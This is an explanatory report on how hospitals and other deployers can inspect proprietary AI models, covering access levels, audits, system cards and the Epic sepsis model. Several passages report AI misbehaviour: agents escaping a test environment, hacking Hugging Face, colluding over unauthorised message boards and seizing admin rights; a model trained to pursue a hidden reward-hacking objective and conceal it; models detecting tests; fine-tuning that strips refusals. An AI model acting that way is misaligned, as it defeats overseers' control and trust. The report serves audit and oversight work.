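# Inspection rights of organisations that deploy proprietary AI models

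## Deployers, vendors and what an inspection right is

An inspection right is an enforceable entitlement to examine something that another party holds. Stockholders can inspect some of a company's records, and many regulators can inspect the firms they supervise. Organisations that use artificial intelligence often want the same right from their suppliers. Banks use AI models to score credit applicants, hospitals use them to sort patients, and public agencies use them to help decide claims. Many of these organisations cannot examine the model they use because another company built it and keeps its workings secret. They usually still have to answer for the results to a patient, a customer, a court or a regulator.

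### The supply chain

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work and decides what to do with the outputs. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes three kinds of company upstream of the deployer. A developer trains a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks. A fine-tuner trains that model further for a particular field, such as law. An integrator (a "downstream provider" in the EU's AI Act) builds a finished product around someone else's model, decides what the product is for and sells it. One large technology company can be developer, integrator and deployer at once. A vendor is any company that sells access to a model, whether or not it trained the model.

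*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. The chain therefore extends beyond the developer to cloud companies, data annotators and chip makers. An automated search of more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 found about 9,700 organisations. They form something more like a network than a line, since a firm can be upstream in one deal and downstream in the next. Because public documents omit private deals, a hospital could not rely on the map to find out whose model is inside a product it is about to buy.

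### A hospital and its triage assistant

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant from a software firm. A nurse in the emergency department types in a patient's symptoms, and the assistant suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient. The software firm has not trained its own model. Its program adds instructions to the nurse's note, sends the text over the internet to a large developer's model, and shows the answer on the nurse's screen as an urgency level.

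Neither the hospital nor the software firm has any part of the model on its computers. The firm reaches it through a managed endpoint, a network address behind which another company runs the model and answers requests. The commands for making these requests form an application programming interface, or API. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, stress that the system stays on the provider's infrastructure and under its control, even while customers use it in many applications. The provider can change the model, and customers may not be able to see enough to reassess it. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "closed-weight" for models that outsiders can reach only in this way. Some developers publish their models (Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek are partly open), and the software firm could run one of those on its own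 machines, but the product the hospital bought in this example uses a closed model.

Often a fourth party, a cloud company, runs the model on the developer's behalf. Amazon does this through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon runs each developer's model in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter, and does not share customers' inputs and outputs with developers. AWS's *Data retention* qualifies this by describing one setting, compulsory for certain models, that allows Amazon to keep the data and share it with the developer, and another under which Amazon stores nothing. The account holder, which in the triage example is the software firm, chooses the setting, so the hospital may not know whether a copy of the nurse's note still exists, or where.

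The table sets out what each party can ordinarily see, assuming that nobody has negotiated anything special.

| | Hospital | Software firm | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's note and the advice that came back | Yes | Usually | Depends on where the model runs and on retention settings |
| The software firm's instructions to the model | No | Yes | Depends on the same things |
| The developer's own standing instructions | No | Usually not | Yes |
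| Technical logs of each request | Only what the product displays | Yes, for its own requests | Yes, for servers it runs |
| The developer's internal test results | Only what the developer releases | Only what the developer releases | Yes |
| The model's weights and internal computations | No | No | Yes |
| What staff did with the advice, and how the patient fared | Yes | No | No |

The rows on instructions reflect how these products layer them. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's input. Developers write one layer, and the companies that build on the model add others. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position is Power* that most parties see only the layer they wrote, and that in some supply chains nobody is well placed to know all the instructions.

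In the last row, the developer is the one missing information. It knows how it trained the model but almost nothing about this emergency department. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a participant in the chain cannot see. Participants generally know whom they deal with directly, perhaps also whom those companies deal with, and little past that. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers tend to keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. Some risks arise only when several suppliers' components interact, and possibly no supplier knows about those.

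The hospital's position limits what it can find out after something goes wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented incident in which a financial advice firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm holds the prompts, the logs and the database that the assistant consults, so it can look for a tampered entry or a malicious instruction. The developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs and reaches a much less certain conclusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the advice firm's access typical of businesses that deploy another company's model. The hospital has less access because it bought a finished product, and the software firm holds the prompts and most of the logs. Without further rights, the hospital is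 in about the same position as the regulator in the example, except that it also has its own patient records.

### The four parts of an inspection right

Corporate law offers a working model of an inspection right. Section 220 of the Delaware Code, the law of the US state where many large American companies are incorporated, lets stockholders inspect a corporation's books and records. It has four parts, and a right over an AI system needs the same four:

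- **Object**, the thing open to examination. Delaware gives a list that includes the stock ledger, board minutes, materials given to the board and three years of annual financial statements.
- **Holder**, the person entitled to examine it. This is any stockholder, who may send an attorney or other agent.
- **Trigger**, the event that brings the right into play. The stockholder must make a written demand under oath, in good faith, for a proper purpose, and must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity.
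- **Remedy**, what happens on refusal. If the corporation refuses, or fails to reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

For the hospital, the object might be every log entry connected with one patient's visit. The holder might be the hospital itself or an expert it appoints. The trigger might be a serious incident, a regulator's request or the passing of a year. The remedy might be a court order, a payment or freedom to leave the contract without penalty. Contracts often fall short on one of these. If the supplier promises only reasonable cooperation with audits, the contract specifies no object, trigger or remedy, and the hospital would struggle to enforce that promise.

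The Delaware statute also shows how an inspection right can be limited. The corporation may impose reasonable confidentiality restrictions and redact passages unrelated to the stockholder's purpose, so a right to inspect need not include a right to publish. The burden of proof depends on the record. To withhold its stock ledger, a corporation must show that the stockholder's purpose is improper, whereas a stockholder who wants board minutes must show that the purpose is proper. For specific records outside the statute's list, the stockholder must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

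The rule on subsidiaries is the most directly relevant to AI. A stockholder can reach a subsidiary's records if the parent company already has them, or if the parent could obtain them through its control of the subsidiary and hand them over without breaching an agreement with an outsider. The software firm corresponds to the parent, but it does not control the developer, and its contract with the developer may forbid it to pass anything on. The hospital's right against the software firm therefore covers only the firm's own files, unless the firm has obtained a matching right from the developer.

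### Disclosure, assurance and testing

Three other ways of learning about a model can pass for inspection, partly because people use the word "audit" for all of them.

Disclosure means that the developer writes a document about the model and the customer reads it. The AI Act, for instance, requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators certain documentation, and integrators of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. Teichmann describes this as a pipeline in which the developer's document feeds into the integrator's, which then goes to the deployer. Disclosure can be detailed and accurate, but the reader cannot check the document against the model itself.

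Assurance means relying on the opinion of an independent third party that has examined the system or the company. How much the opinion is worth depends on what the third party could see, which varies a great deal. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguished two activities that were both called algorithm audits. A bias audit is a targeted check for one kind of fault, while a regulatory inspection uses several tools to assess broadly whether a system complies with rules or norms. A hospital told that a product "passed an audit" needs to know which kind was done.

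The terms an investigator works under also matter. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers had access by agreement, on terms in which OpenAI had a large say, and everyone else received assurance in the form of the report.

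Testing means observing the system from outside. The hospital can invent a hundred patients, type in their symptoms and see what the assistant recommends. It can do this without anyone's confidential files, and it learns how the product handles cases like its own, which it cannot learn from any document. But a test examines the system only as it is today, so it cannot recover what the assistant received and answered on a particular night in March, or which instructions were in force at the time. For that, the hospital needs records held by the software firm or the developer.

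### Trade secrets and levels of access

Vendors that refuse inspection usually cite trade secrecy. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. US federal law and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive both apply roughly this test. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration and has no fixed term, but it loses protection once the information becomes generally known. A vendor can let someone bound to confidentiality inspect a trade secret without losing that protection, although each additional person who sees it adds some risk of a leak.

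Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, fit this definition well. They are very expensive to produce but easy to copy, because they are stored as a computer file. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list theft of the weights among the risks of deeper access, along with subtler leaks. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out details of its size and architecture, and one who works for several developers may carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards used in other industries can probably contain these risks. Developers guard their methods for similar reasons. Meta said that it withheld the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model "for competitive reasons". In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the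 Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) cite this statement among the arguments companies use to resist giving evidence in court. Vendors also have reasons unrelated to competition. Logs can contain other people's private data, and a full account of a model's safeguards would help someone trying to defeat them.

Black-box access lets a person send inputs to a model and see only its outputs, while white-box access lets them examine the model's weights and its internal computations as it runs. Access can also fall between the two. Goyal and colleagues describe levels of access that start with the output alone, then add the model's raw scores, and then add its internal layers one at a time, beginning with the layer closest to the output.

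"Grey-box" is a less dependable term. Charnock and colleagues use it for a limited view of the internals, such as those word probabilities. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for someone who has the logs and prompts but cannot see the internals. A contract that promised grey-box access without listing what it covered would risk a dispute.

Discussions of who should get which level of access hardly mention deployers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches five kinds of auditor to the access they typically have. Developers' internal teams get white-box access, trusted outside auditors get grey-box access, and regulators get one or the other, while independent researchers and users get only black-box access. A hospital that has bought a triage assistant fits best among the users, although it has duties to its patients that an ordinary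 chatbot user does not.

### What there is to inspect, and by what means

Four things that vendors hold matter most to a deployer. Weights are the model itself. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model does, run by the vendor, the deployer or a third party. System prompts shape the model's behaviour in a given product, often without the user's knowledge. Logs record a model's inputs, outputs and actions, with the version and settings that produced them.

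A deployer, or someone acting in its interest, has six main means of reaching them:

- A disclosure law obliges a vendor to publish information or hand it to named parties.
- An audit clause is a contract term that lets the customer, or an agent of the customer, examine specified records or systems.
- In a source-code review, an expert reads the human-written program around and behind a model, normally under strict confidentiality.
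- A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters.
- Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits code or weights with a neutral agent, who releases them if a stated event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy.
- In a regulator's inspection, a public authority uses its legal powers to examine the vendor directly. The authority holds this right, and the hospital may never learn what it found.

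## Model weights and internal computations

Software turns the words of the nurse's note into numbers and passes them through the layers of the triage assistant's model. Each layer combines what it receives with its own share of the weights and passes the result on. Engineers call these intermediate results "activations" and the layers between input and output "hidden layers". The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every word that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a word.

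A hospital that deploys a proprietary model sees only the model's output text. Someone with the weights can rerun the computation, stop it at any layer and change it.

### What the weights let an inspector do

A single activation means little to a human reader, so an inspector usually trains a probe, a small model that predicts one fact from the activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An outside tester can only look for pandering in conversations, while an inspector with the weights can check whether a probe can tell conservative users from liberal ones by the activations alone. If it cannot, that is fairly strong evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. A hospital could run the same test for patients' ethnicity, using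 notes that never mention it. A successful probe would prove less, because activations can contain information that the model does not use.

The weights also let an inspector calculate gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the input changed slightly. A program can use gradients to search step by step for inputs that make the model fail, whereas a tester without them has to guess. Casper and colleagues note that researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by running this kind of search on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones. The inputs often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to type them.

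Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers had shown by 2024 that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a small number of new examples could undo almost all of that training. An inspector can use the same method to find out what a model is still able to do when it doesn't refuse.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest thing to find without access to a model's internals. Someone may have trained the model to misbehave only when a rare phrase appears, and no finite number of test cases can rule that out. Studying the internal computations can provide evidence that a fault is absent, although Casper and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this thoroughly for large models.

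Few hospitals could do this work themselves. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is more than many data-centre processors can hold, and retraining all of it takes several times as much memory. Fine-tuning also depends on settings that developers often find only after weeks or months of trials, so an inspector without the developer's code is at a large disadvantage. Probes take much less computing power to train, but they need hundreds or thousands of answers labelled to show which ones were wrong or biased. A hospital may be better placed than the developer to provide these labels, because its records show which patients turned out to be seriously ill.

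### The argument over black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access, supplemented by little more than summary documents. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated and argued that deeper access allows far more scrutiny. Besides access to the weights, they wanted auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, meaning the developer's documentation, code, training data and internal test results.

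Some practitioners disagreed. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an auditor whose company does black-box work replied that the paper was what happens when academics write about work done mostly outside academia.

In a 2025 experiment described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Marks and colleagues had one team train a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model was to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The team also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. Other teams, which did not know the objective, then audited the model using behavioural tests, tools for reading its internals and analysis of its training data. Several teams identified the objective. Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about access because a team with the weights and the training data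 succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed.

But the team that failed had no training data either, and the teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of it, so the experiment cannot show how much the weights alone contributed. This matters to a deployer deciding what to ask for, because a developer could let an expert search its training data without exposing the weights.

### How much access an audit needs

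Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of each of an auditor's resources. They used a probe to stand in for the auditor and varied access (how many layers of the audited model the probe can read), data (how many queries the auditor can make) and computing power (how many parameters the probe has). For each combination, they trained a probe 64 times with different random seeds and scored it on unseen cases. Contour lines join the combinations that score equally well. If a line connects a combination with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

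**Fairness gaps.** One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. For a model *f* that answers yes or no, the gap is

Δ = | average of *f* in group 1 − average of *f* in group 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for a wide gap between their average outputs for two groups and penalising others for it, so that the gaps would vary. A probe then estimated each gap using between 4 and 100 queries. On a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1, a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, since the gap is calculated from outputs, which the auditor can already see. A hospital that wants to know whether its assistant rates women as less urgent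 than men would gain more from running extra test cases than from seeing the weights.

**Manipulated answers.** Here, a dishonest developer receives one query and returns the model's response to another. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose each substitute query to resemble the original but get the opposite answer. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

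With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. The raw score added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, plausibly because it keeps traces of the query the model actually received. The probe therefore averaged about 0.69 with full access across all budgets, including very small ones. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data made little difference.

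The last task, on lies, used four open-weight language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion weights. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The table gives the average AUROC, with the first figure calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17.

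| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access therefore helped far more on Mistral, and a rule about access that suits one model may be wrong for another.

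The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one unfamiliar kind, the model chose a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. On these lies the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, which is no better than guessing, and access to more layers made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive. A vendor offering a hospital such a lie detector would need to show that it works on the kinds of case the hospital handles.

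The classifiers in the first two tasks are much simpler than a triage assistant, with five numbers as input and three small hidden layers. The researchers trained their probes on more than a thousand similar models with known answers, which an auditor examining one unfamiliar product would not have. The contour plots show the best of the 64 runs, so an auditor with a single attempt should expect worse results. "Access" in these experiments meant seeing activations. The probes could not fine-tune the audited model or calculate its gradients, so the study does not show how much access to the weights would add.

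I would still expect the central recommendation to hold up outside the laboratory.

 Goyal and colleagues advise regulators to specify access, data and computing power together, for a stated audit question, instead of arguing about access alone.

### Theft, copying and secure access

The main objection to giving deployers the weights is that anyone with a copy could run the model without paying for it or train away its refusals. A developer with thousands of customers would have thousands of copies to protect, and a thief would need to steal only the least secure one.

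Attackers also target specialist evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer cannot recall stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen key.

Withholding the weights does not remove the risk entirely. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with ordinary API access extracted some of a model's training data or trained another model to imitate it.

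Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a real danger, but argue that auditors do not need their own copy of the weights. A developer could let auditors run analyses on its servers through an interface that prevents them from downloading the weights. Auditors might first write their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because some results that look harmless, such as certain products of weights and activations, may be enough to reconstruct the weights.

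Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities. They would have to follow confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues add that developers already take a similar risk of leaks with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

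These safeguards work better for a few experts than for thousands of customers each sending a team. A group of hospitals might more realistically share one appointed expert. Some regulators have statutory powers to access source code, and an escrow agent may hold a copy of the weights, but neither arrangement usually lets a hospital examine the model.

### Open-weight models

A deployer can avoid the dispute by choosing a model whose weights are public. Vadlamani and colleagues link the wider adoption of partly open models to users' ability to evaluate them independently. If the software firm built its triage assistant on such a model and installed it on the hospital's servers, the hospital could read activations, train probes and fine-tune a test copy without asking the developer.

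The hospital would also have to pay for the hardware and the specialists, and take over security work that a developer does for a hosted model. Anyone who altered the hospital's copy could remove its safety training by training it further on a few examples. Published weights often come without the full training data, which the successful teams in the hidden-objective experiment relied on heavily. An open-weight model gives the hospital white-box access, but the hospital may therefore still need the developer's cooperation to find out why the model behaves as it does.

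### METR's investigation at OpenAI

A few outsiders have worked inside the leading developers since the summer of 2026, and the terms of their work have affected what they could find. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the results and terms of the six-day inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test contributed.

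Within that scope, the investigators read transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They had about 285 selected transcripts during the first two visits. For the third, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

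OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It had already said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Both matters were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. A company that uses OpenAI's agents would especially want to know about the wider pattern, since its own agents might do something similar.

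The cut-off date also left some doubt about the evidence in scope. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that held the message records, and OpenAI copied those records on 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from the days in between. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the records but could not rule it out. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that its own researchers could not access it either.

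OpenAI used its right of redaction to limit direct excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. METR's private report had contained more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased others. METR also acknowledged that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with an enforceable right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

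### Embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that level of access on 12 September.

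OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

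NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto publication, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had tighter terms for their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"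 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether, though it made no redactions.

Deeper access allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic on a specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

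Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

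The chair of a UK House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December 2026. White declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A hospital that uses Anthropic's models has the same published version as the committee.

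## Vendor evaluations and the deployer's own tests

A hospital that cannot examine the internals of the model behind its triage assistant can still ask how well the model performs. It might want the vendor's published results, which anyone can read, or the test questions, the model's answers and the scores, so that it can check the results and find the cases that resemble its own patients. Or it might want permission to run its own tests and share the results.

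Vendors share published results freely, but a deployer's access to the test material and permission to publish usually depend on the contract. Both can matter a great deal, as when one US hospital tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on its own patients and found that it performed far worse than the vendor's figures had suggested.

### What system cards contain

Developers publish most of their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agent safety, alignment, model welfare, and capabilities. Health care takes up less than two pages, which report scores on HealthBench (a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors) and on a professional version of it.

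Other findings in the card would interest a hospital. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat service, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The hospital would have to ask whether the software firm's system prompt includes similar instructions.

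Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself. Fable and Mythos share the same weights but have different safeguards, and the card states which one each test used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its main safety benchmarks consist of deliberately difficult conversations, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI ran those tests without the extra safeguards used in its products. It adds that readers should generally not compare the scores with those in earlier cards. A hospital therefore cannot take an error rate for its own patients from the card, or infer a trend from successive cards.

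OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs. For 19 days, a hospital that relied on the card had the wrong figures for the part most relevant to its work. It could have found the mistake only by checking the raw results or running the test again.

Models often detect that they are being tested, so good results in a vendor's safety tests may overstate how well a model behaves with real users. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation.

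Cards leave out much of what would help a reader interpret the scores. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not disclose Claude Fable 5's number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods. Without access to the training data, a hospital cannot tell whether it included the test questions. The card also describes the model rather than the product the hospital is buying. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that failures can come from how a company collects data or connects the parts of a system, and a benchmark score for the model alone would not reflect either.

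### Test material and raw results

If a hospital had the questions and answers, it could check what an average score doesn't show: whether any of the questions concern triage, whether the marking was sensible and whether the errors mostly affected one kind of patient.

Vendors have a legitimate reason to keep test questions private. Public questions can end up in the training data of later models, and the test then stops measuring anything useful. Developers can also tune a product to a known test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal and a 1990s dispute between Pendragon and Sun Microsystems over a software benchmark.

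One compromise is to release a sample of the test questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. They chose the sample to cover every type of question and a range of difficulty, and scores on it closely track scores on the whole test. They also published the full instructions for the AI model that marked the answers. A vendor could offer a hospital something similar, with the marks for every question broken down by type of patient, without releasing the whole test.

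### Permission to test and publish

Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. Engineers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin. DeWitt's tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow, and Oracle responded by adding such a ban to its licence.

AI vendors' terms differ between standard and negotiated contracts, and vendors revise them, so a hospital has to read the version it is about to sign. It should look for a ban on publishing results and for limits on sharing them with other customers, on the number of automated requests, and on deliberately provoking bad answers, which a vendor might treat as misuse. The software firm's contract with the developer may add limits that the hospital never sees.

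Researchers do publish comparisons. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, published scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside Google's own. Several American hospital systems have published unflattering results for a product they were paying for. But a hospital doesn't gain the right to publish because others have done so without penalty. It needs a contract term allowing it to test the product, keep the results, share them with its regulator and other customers, and publish them.

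### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. But it was proprietary, and the obvious place to look up its accuracy was the vendor's information sheet.

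*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with outcomes for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model scores 1.

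With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, a model gets credit for predicting what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but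 that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

Disputes over evaluations are common. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the argument over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. Using the same data, the developer replied that the tool was fair by a different measure, under which a given score means the same risk for every group.

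The Michigan researchers discovered the problem using the model's scores and their own patients' outcomes. They did not need the weights or Epic's test data. To explain the problem, they also had to know how Epic had defined sepsis, which they could learn only from Epic.

Other hospitals found much the same. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, report that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases across 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, report that the AUROC at those hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely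 better than guessing, to 0.72.

Patel and colleagues combined the published tests of several Epic models. The original sepsis model averaged 0.65, and a model meant to identify patients near the end of life scored 0.76, below the 0.89 Epic had reported. However, the model for spotting patients who are getting worse scored 0.79, close to Epic's reported 0.80.

### What has changed since

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different method, based on decision trees, and each health system can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

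In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It did better than the original at every site. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were also much closer to what the hospitals found. The researchers got those figures from a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic.

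| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
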